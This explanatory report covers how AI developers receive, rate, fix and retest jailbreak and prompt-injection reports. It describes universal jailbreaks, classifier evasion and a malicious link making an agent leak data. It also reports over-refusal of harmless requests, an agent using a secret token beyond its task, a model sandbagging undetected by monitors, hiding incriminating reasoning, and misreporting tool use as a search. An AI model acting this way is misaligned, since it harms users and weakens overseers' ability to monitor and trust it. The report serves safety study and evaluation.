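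A developer can also reject a report. PPC Land describes researchers who told Perplexity that a malicious link could make Comet leak private information. Perplexity reportedly saw no security impact and marked their reports "not applicable". A rejected report may have no fix date, and leaving it out of the average would make the developer appear to fix failures faster.

Even a public, fixed flaw can lack a usable starting date. Varonis also found SearchLeak, a flaw that could expose emails and files through Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft gave it an official vulnerability number on 4 June 2026. Microsoft could have assigned the number at almost any stage of the repair, so we can't use that date to calculate patch latency.

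### The difficulty of reporting a jailbreak

All eleven cases concern attacks that could harm the agent's user. None is a typical misuse jailbreak, in which the user gets a model to help with a crime or a weapon. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no safe and reliable way to report such jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

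OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, finding and communication. A participant may therefore know how long a fix took but be unable to publish it.

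Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm before the developer fixes it. The case for secrecy is much weaker once a fix has been in place for some time, especially if the researcher publishes only dates and a general description. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think NDAs should continue to cover full prompts and harmful replies, but should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period.

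They also want researchers to be free to warn governments and other developers. The current terms leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can tell all of them. In early 2025, SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported that jailbreaks OpenAI had already patched in ChatGPT worked on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so OpenAI's fixes didn't protect people using those models.

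#### An automated reply from xAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs researchers to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. By 3 August 2026, more than nine months later, the only response had been automated.

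The company may have fixed the jailbreak without replying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report is still open. Counting this one report as open for those nine months would raise the Kaplan–Meier median from 112 to 135 days.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, because a written record could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which an unmonitored inbox would also have caused.

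#### Google's objection

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark a reply as unsafe but had nowhere to explain how they had produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but warns that submitting it may not lead to any action.

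One argument against the view that fixes need long-term effort is that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues partly support this argument, but the best classifier was much less effective against new variants than against familiar attacks, and no attacker tried to adapt to it.

Google is probably right that nobody can quickly remove the general weakness that makes jailbreaks possible, but that isn't a good reason to refuse detailed reports. A developer can use a report to build a stopgap within days and keep the example for later training. Early reports are even more useful if the lasting fix will take a long time.

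#### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has taken a more open approach to cybersecurity jailbreaks since the withdrawal of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak that works on the model, and they don't have to sign an NDA. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay researchers, which may reduce the number of reports, but the programme could eventually produce dated timelines for misuse jailbreaks.

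Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic opened this channel while keeping its programme for biological and chemical risks secret. Another reason may be that defenders often need the details of a software flaw to repair it, whereas circulating a method for obtaining weapons instructions has much less public benefit. Neither reason justifies keeping the date of a fix secret forever.

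### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A developer with several open reports has to decide which to fix first. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this kind of assessment. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools offer the same help | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
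| Breadth | The method works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs much skill and effort to use it | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The method is public or very easy to find |

The total places a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. This fits Anthropic's position on the Fable 5 jailbreak, which it considered minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

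The rating also depends on when someone makes it. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero now because every ordinary scanner detects Log4Shell.

A rating can also rise while a developer works on a fix. A method that a trusted researcher keeps secret may score zero for discoverability, but it would get the maximum score if someone posted it online. Developers should therefore reassess the ratings of open reports.

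Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They can raise it when no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. A developer that underestimates this delay may therefore set the level too low. Other reasons to raise it include an exceptionally dangerous output and a combination with another open flaw.

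The draft sets no deadline for a fix at any level. Anthropic promises to begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks once it confirms their severity, but that promise includes no deadline for finishing. CISA's rules for US agencies, by comparison, set fixed deadlines based on similar judgements about ordinary software flaws. A CJS rating can help a developer decide what to fix first, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether a fix is late.

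The scale also covers only cybersecurity misuse, so it wouldn't rate an injection that stole a user's emails or a jailbreak that produced biological weapons advice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposes broader criteria in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). They cover how many requests a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people can use it, and whether it works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task.

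CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and decide how serious it is. Their response could range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. A more dangerous jailbreak would require a faster response, but CNAS doesn't propose deadlines.

### Publishing how long fixes take

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and send them to every affected developer. It would rate their severity and keep the details secret for a limited time while developers worked on a fix. It would then publish statistics for each model, including the number of reported jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix. They think this could eventually support mandatory deadlines, but don't suggest how long those should be.

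Under the 90-day secrecy period common in software, at least four of the eleven flaws in the table would have become public before the developer finished a fix. A longer period would protect users from copycats but leave them uninformed for longer. The clearinghouse could ease this tradeoff by publishing the report date and severity at 90 days while withholding the method.

Part of the system needed to record fix dates already exists. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988, and in early 2025 it published an advisory about a ChatGPT jailbreak. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. But developers don't have to respond to those reports, so the tool alone can't ensure that anyone records a fix date.

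Published averages could easily mislead readers unless the clearinghouse also counted rejected and open reports. Suppose two developers each receive 20 reports. The first accepts them all and fixes 18 in a median of 15 days. The second rejects 15 as outside its rules and fixes the five easiest in a median of three days. The second developer would appear five times faster despite fixing 13 fewer problems.

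Someone other than the developer would also need to retest each fix, since some attacks still worked after Perplexity's and Anthropic's first fixes. If a developer retires a model before fixing a jailbreak, the clearinghouse should keep the case open until someone has tested the jailbreak on the model's replacement.

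## Whether fixes hold when evaluators test again

A fix may block a reported jailbreak but leave the underlying weakness in place, so variants nobody has reported could still work. Retesting the original attack can't distinguish this from a fix that removes the weakness, because the attack fails in both cases. Evaluators have to try new attacks to tell the difference.

Suppose a system has 100 jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and a skilled tester needs six hours on average to find one. If the developer blocks only that one, finding another takes less than four minutes longer on average. Fixing a whole class that includes 90 of the 100 raises the average to 60 hours. The time to the next break is therefore a much better measure of a fix than rerunning the old attack.

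In 2025, CAISI and the UK's AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, both before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole kind of vulnerability instead of patching the single exploit. The paper doesn't say how long this took or how many similar attacks still worked afterwards. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, so a weak jailbreak can be worth fixing even if it looks harmless.

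Many classifier updates probably block more than the specific attack that was reported but less than the whole class of similar attacks. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the best update stopped most unseen variants but did much better against familiar attacks.

### AISI's repeated tests of OpenAI's safeguards

AISI's work with OpenAI is the longest published series of retests. It began in May 2025 with safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again.

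Some of the resulting product fixes closed routes by which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Closing such a route can stop the whole class of attacks that relied on it. OpenAI's further training of its classifiers is harder to judge. OpenAI tested its monitoring against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks, which is a better test than a single attack but covers only attacks AISI had already found. However, new jailbreaks had become harder to find by the end.

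In cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the last update may have worked but doesn't count as a verified fix.

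AISI did get to retest GPT-5.6, and it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the release on 9 July 2026, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reports that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. This suggests that OpenAI was mostly fixing individual jailbreaks, or classes of jailbreaks too narrow to slow AISI down much.

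OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but AISI still found a universal jailbreak. The amount blocked depends mostly on what ordinary users and unskilled attackers send, so it can rise even if the safeguards still have the single gap that a universal jailbreak requires.

The series doesn't show that OpenAI's fixes got worse between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 tests covered biology, while the later ones covered cybersecurity. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 also found a lower catch rate in cybersecurity. AISI may also have become better at finding jailbreaks.

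### An attack that fell from 10% to zero

OpenAI has published one clear before-and-after result. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark that requires a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. An attack counted as successful only if the model completed the task, which could take hundreds of tool calls.

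| Test on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Sol with the jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability, so an attacker who got it past the safeguards could have used nearly all of that ability. The original safeguards stopped most attempts, and the improved ones stopped all of them.

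This result is good evidence that OpenAI blocked that attack, but weak evidence about others. OpenAI used the attack to decide how to strengthen the safeguards, then tested them against the same attack. The attack also stayed the same, whereas a real attacker would change it once it was blocked. OpenAI may have blocked a whole class of attacks, but the result would look the same if it had blocked only this one. AISI's discovery of other universal jailbreaks in the same model is more informative about which vulnerabilities remained.

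Even for this attack, the true success rate could be above zero, although no successes were observed. If OpenAI ran each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks once, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on that rate at about 0.2%. A smaller sample would raise the limit.

### Private testers and the next model

OpenAI says that by GPT-5.6's release it had mitigated everything its four private red-teaming organisations had found since 3 June. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or whether they checked the fixes. An attack had to work on several examples to count as universal. OpenAI then tried the successful attacks on longer benchmarks to see whether they still worked in agent tasks.

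OpenAI retested more systematically before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI reports three kinds of test on the model and its safeguards together.

| Test | What it can reveal | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating known jailbreaks | Whether old fixes still work | No material regressions |
| Varying known attacks systematically | Whether the fixes cover close variants | No successful exploits on the benchmark |
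| Searching for new techniques | Whether other weaknesses remain | More jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, which OpenAI then mitigated |

The result for variants is the best published evidence that OpenAI's protection now extends beyond the exact attacks in earlier reports. But the definition of success was fairly demanding, so a variant that got useful advice from Astra without producing a working exploit would not have counted. The search for new techniques shows that other weaknesses remained, even in a model that resisted the old attacks.

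These tests can't separate the effect of retraining from that of runtime changes, because Astra had both. A separate test of the model without its production safeguards suggests that retraining helped. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused most of the prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse more than the attacks it trained on. But OpenAI chose prompts designed to break earlier models, which makes Astra's improvement over those models look larger than it would on a neutral set.

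Four private organisations also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The tests differed from those for GPT-5.6, which may explain part of what looks like a big improvement. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and also preserve the model's ability on a cybersecurity benchmark. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the reasoning of the model that screens replies, while OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions for the Astra testers. Testers with less information will probably find fewer jailbreaks in the same number of hours.

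SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, using a broad set of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, and Astra's refused 82.9%. That is a substantial improvement, but Astra still answered about one in six. The test doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to get answers to the requests Astra refused.

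### Retests of Anthropic's and Google's models

Testing only publicly known attacks can make safeguards look stronger than they are, as Anthropic's Fable 5 shows. Before the model's release in June 2026, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on the launch version. The model complied with none of the requests for help with a cyberattack, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. AISI also tested the launch version and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

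Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports AISI's interim finding that, after about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. So the results don't establish that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than GPT-5.5's, which AISI broke completely in six hours.

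Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, had developed a jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version. This is a rare measurement of how long an improved safeguard held against an existing attack. The adapted jailbreak got Claude Opus 4.8, running with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs also bypassed the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's changes therefore made the attack take more work but did not remove the weakness.

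Anthropic has published CAISI's favourable judgement of Fable 5's original and updated safeguards, but no success rates that CAISI measured. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return on 30 June, but it thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's severity scale, so a serious jailbreak one level down remains possible.

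Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, so some of what the June classifier blocked may now be allowed. Anyone retesting that jailbreak would first have to decide whether to apply the old rules or the new ones. An attack that produces behaviour the developer now permits is no longer a jailbreak, but permitting the behaviour doesn't make the model harder to manipulate.

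There seems to be no published case in which outside evaluators broke a Google model's safeguards, waited for a fix and tested again. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. That makes it unlikely that any large developer has solved the problem, but it doesn't show how well Google's fixes hold.

### Time to fix and time to the next break

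A quick fix gives little protection if the next jailbreak arrives even more quickly. Suppose each fix takes F days, and someone then needs B days to find another jailbreak. If this cycle repeats, a working jailbreak exists for this share of the time:

Share of time open = F / (F + B)

The table uses Anthropic's figure of one to ten days for ordinary classifier adjustments. The six hours is how long AISI took with GPT-5.5, the five days is how long Trajectory Labs took to adapt its attack, and the 30 days is hypothetical.

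| Time to fix | Next break after 6 hours | Next break after 5 days | Next break after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 days | 98% | 67% | 25% |

If testers can find a new jailbreak in six hours, cutting the repair time from ten days to one still leaves the system open to attack 80% of the time. To keep it closed 90% of the time, each one-day repair would have to hold for nine days. A ten-day repair that holds for 30 days leaves the system open 25% of the time. A slow fix for a class of jailbreaks can therefore protect users better than a fast fix for a single jailbreak, if something limits the damage in the meantime.

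Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best experts. If they held for four days and each fix took one day, an expert group that kept attacking would have a working jailbreak 20% of the time. The formula underestimates this share in one respect, because attackers can keep searching while the developer works on a fix and may have the next jailbreak ready when it arrives.

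The speed of an individual fix is weak evidence of how long it will hold. OpenAI fixed the flaws behind CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but it hasn't reported how long it then took anyone to find another attack that worked.

### What testers have that attackers lack

Developers can reasonably reply that these tests make their safeguards look weaker than they are. In 2025, AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, use versions of the models without some of their guardrails and switch off individual safeguards. OpenAI had also disabled account bans for the testers. With GPT-5.6, AISI knew the exact wording of the policies and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Most attackers would lack this access and would probably need much longer than the six hours AISI took with GPT-5.5.

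Developers give testers these advantages so they can find jailbreaks that can then be fixed before anyone misuses them. AISI's steady supply of jailbreaks doesn't mean that criminals have the same supply.

Attackers without special access seem to struggle. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with Anthropic in which people attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June, they had made about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, both among the simpler tasks. But the participants couldn't automate their attacks through an API or go back a step after a block, and a real attacker might be able to do both. Most real attackers probably fall between these participants and AISI.

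Attackers who have to make more attempts also have more chances to get caught, as the warnings that AISI set off in 2025 suggest. If an attacker triggered 1,000 warnings while developing a jailbreak and OpenAI banned each account after 20, they would need 50 accounts, and the pattern of new accounts might expose the attacker. A fix that doubled the attempts needed would also double the accounts needed, so even an imperfect fix makes bans more effective.

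AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The same increase would turn a six-hour job into six 40-hour weeks. Many casual misusers would give up long before that, though a well-funded group might not. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards like Fable 5's are "speed bumps rather than barricades" for attackers with time and resources.

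Partial protection is particularly useful against long tasks. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the work grows rapidly for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each one. If each step of a 50-step attack has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, the whole attack has only an 8% chance. An attacker who can retry a blocked step will do better, so Anthropic let its own automated attacker go back and try again. It still completed only 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty, so AISI's results against GPT-5.6 are more worrying than a longer list of narrow jailbreaks would be.

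Bans and the rising effort needed to find a jailbreak mainly hinder the person who develops it. Once that person publishes it, others can copy it in a few attempts and may trigger hardly any warnings. A quick fix for that one jailbreak is most valuable at this point, because it makes the published version useless to everyone who copied it, and most of them won't have the skill to find another.

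## What each kind of fix breaks

A fix that permanently stops an attack can still leave users worse off if it breaks something that used to work. These regressions differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they affect, how soon anyone notices them, how easily the developer can undo them and how much testing it takes to find them before release.

| | Retraining | Classifier update | Policy change |
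|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any of the model's behaviour | Requests near the classifier's boundary | One tool or account for a removed permission; every task for a prompt edit |
| Visibility | Low, because many replies change slightly | High for blocked requests if users get a notice; very low for harmful requests that get through | High for a removed permission; often low for a prompt edit |
| Reversibility | Easy while the old version still runs, harder later | Easy, but the old gap reopens | Usually one edit, but the old gap may reopen |
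| Cost of testing | Highest | Moderate, with labelled examples of both harmful and harmless requests | Low for a removed permission; much higher for a prompt edit |

Someone can edit a prompt in a minute, but the model reads the prompt before every task, so a bad sentence in it can do damage almost as widely as bad training.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. A test score reveals only the difference between them:

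Change in score = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

If a new model gets 20 more cases right out of 1,000, it may have 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or 120 positive and 100 negative. The score is the same, but in the second case 100 things that used to work no longer do, which can break products that depend on them.

Negative flips happen because the same weights produce all of a model's replies, so training that changes one reply can disturb others. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Retraining can also weaken a model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions made it more likely to answer harmful requests. That model is old, but the finding is a good reason to retest refusals after any retraining, even when it has nothing to do with safety.

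### Biology refusals from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's biology tests show how a correction in one direction can cause a regression in the other. The figures below come from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and cover the models alone, without classifiers. Dual-use requests are requests that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon.

| Model | Safe replies to severe requests | Safe replies to dual-use requests | Harmless requests handled without over-refusing |
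|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was much safer than GPT-5.2 on severe requests, but it refused twice as many harmless ones. GPT-5.5 corrected most of this over-refusal, and Sol reduced it further. With Sol, refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1% of harmless requests, while unsafe replies rose from 4.2% to 5.7% of severe ones. OpenAI calls the rise in unsafe replies a slight safety regression, though it is a relative increase of about a third.

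These averages give a range for the number of flips, not an exact count. Sol's score on severe requests fell by 1.5 points, so at least 1.5% of those cases were negative flips. The most there could be is 5.7%, the share of severe requests Sol failed. On harmless requests, negative flips can't exceed 1.1%, because Sol got nearly everything right.

How seriously to take the decline depends on which of those limits is closer to the truth. Suppose the test had 1,000 severe prompts. If Sol newly failed 15 and newly passed none, it had clearly got worse. If it newly failed 57 and newly passed 42, the same net decline could easily be chance. OpenAI could show which is closer by publishing how many prompts changed in each direction, which it would already know if it ran both models on the same prompts.

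Whether the trade was worthwhile also depends on how common each kind of request is. If 100 of every million biology requests were severe, then at the test's rates Sol would refuse about 72,000 fewer harmless requests per million than GPT-5.5 and give 1.5 more unsafe replies. If the monitor around the model caught 94.8% of those unsafe replies, as it did in a separate test of high-risk biology cases, about one extra unsafe reply would reach a user for every 13 million requests. The real numbers are probably lower, since OpenAI's test prompts are harder than ordinary traffic. Sol's regression therefore seems tolerable, though a single reply that helped someone make a weapon could do more harm than a great many needless refusals.

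Astra later did better than Sol on both severe and dual-use requests while losing only 1.1 points on harmless ones, so retraining doesn't have to trade one error for the other. But the gain came with an entirely new model, released 56 days after Sol. The improvement also looks more mixed with the classifiers on. In SecureBio's outside test of the whole system, refusals of harmful requests rose, but the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% with Sol to 95.3% with Astra.

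### Damage outside the target

OpenAI was watching biology refusals closely because it was training them. Regressions in behaviour that a developer isn't training are easier to miss, especially when the overall result is good. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. It also received fewer minor flags, but it searched for credentials more often than Sol did. In one simulated task, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

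Retraining can also weaken a safeguard outside the model. OpenAI relies on AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, the monitors missed it. Astra can also do harder tasks without writing any reasoning, so a monitor can judge only its actions.

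OpenAI hasn't found the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't reward the model for how its reasoning looked, and it saw Astra's control over its reasoning increase during reinforcement learning. Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, so this may be a reasonable trade-off for now. But in the incidents with known dates, detection usually took longer than containment, and it could take even longer if a model's reasoning reveals less.

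### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

No developer can write a test for everything that retraining might break. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for problems without writing a test for each one. OpenAI has the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations, then searches the new replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. OpenAI later counts them in real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

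OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, covering August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

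The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A team that had just tried to train the habit away would have wrongly concluded from this forecast that it was nearly gone. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

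A much simpler forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that guess on only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. But a forecast of no change can't identify regressions, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Across the releases studied, it predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance.

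For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated both the old and new models and compared the results, so that errors common to both would mostly cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a loose statistical threshold that would flag about two of every 20 unchanged categories by chance, so one or both of these changes may not be real. It also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

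Forecasts are hard to check because misbehaviour rates drift even when the model stays the same, as users change what they ask and developers edit the system prompt. Williams and colleagues found that, in many categories, rates varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. A rise in complaints in the week after a fix may therefore have another cause.

Simulation has two advantages over ordinary tests. It can find failures nobody thought to test for, and it would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. Models are also less likely to recognize it as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. This matters for checking a fix because a model might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. This second advantage may be shrinking, though. Astra's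 reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

The method is poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a failure at that rate would occur 500 times. The sample also comes from ordinary use of the old model, so it can't show how attackers will respond to the new one.

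Outsiders can run a rougher version of the same check. Williams and colleagues got an average error of a factor of 2.44 using public WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large regression in chat after someone else retrains a model, but nobody has shown that the check works for agents.

### Fable 5's false positives

A classifier update leaves the main model's abilities intact, but users lose access to any ability the classifier blocks by mistake. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic accepted this because it thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after release, the question "What is protein?" sent the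 user to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer within days.

The blocks also made Fable 5's abilities hard to measure. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the customer had turned on the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects independent testers' results from before the model was withdrawn in June.

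| Test | Share refused or diverted | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks | Still ranked first, with Opus 4.8's answers included |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions | Still the highest score recorded, at 53% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | At least 37% of questions | 93.2% with the fallback, 55.6% with refusals counted as failures |
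| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | About 35% of tasks | Passed 22.8% of tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 took over |

The 37% figure for GPQA Diamond is inferred from the scores, not stated in the article. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered at least that share of the questions after Fable 5's classifier flagged them. Counting those refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

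The results on long tasks are the most relevant to agents, because the system could switch models partway through a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so a user could easily blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes. Switching may not have caused the lower pass rate, since the diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with.

These results describe the classifiers at launch, and Anthropic could change them at any time. This makes it harder for outsiders to detect a regression, because a lower score next month might mean that Anthropic had changed the model, the classifier's boundary or the fallback.

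The June update that blocked Amazon's jailbreak increased false positives in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor, the update prevented little harm and mainly helped get the model back online. But the extra false positives may have been a small drawback compared with the harm prevented if the jailbreak was as serious as the government believes.

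Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by applying different rules to different users. Under its default safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write code that demonstrates a software flaw. Defenders often need such code to decide what to repair first. For the selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, Astra completes 92%. This lets OpenAI help the defenders it has vetted without weakening the classifier for attackers, but everyone else with a legitimate need still gets the refusals.

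### Whether the narrower biology classifier lets more harm through

Anthropic's August update went in the opposite direction from the June one and narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Users can now get help with symptoms, lab results and coursework, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

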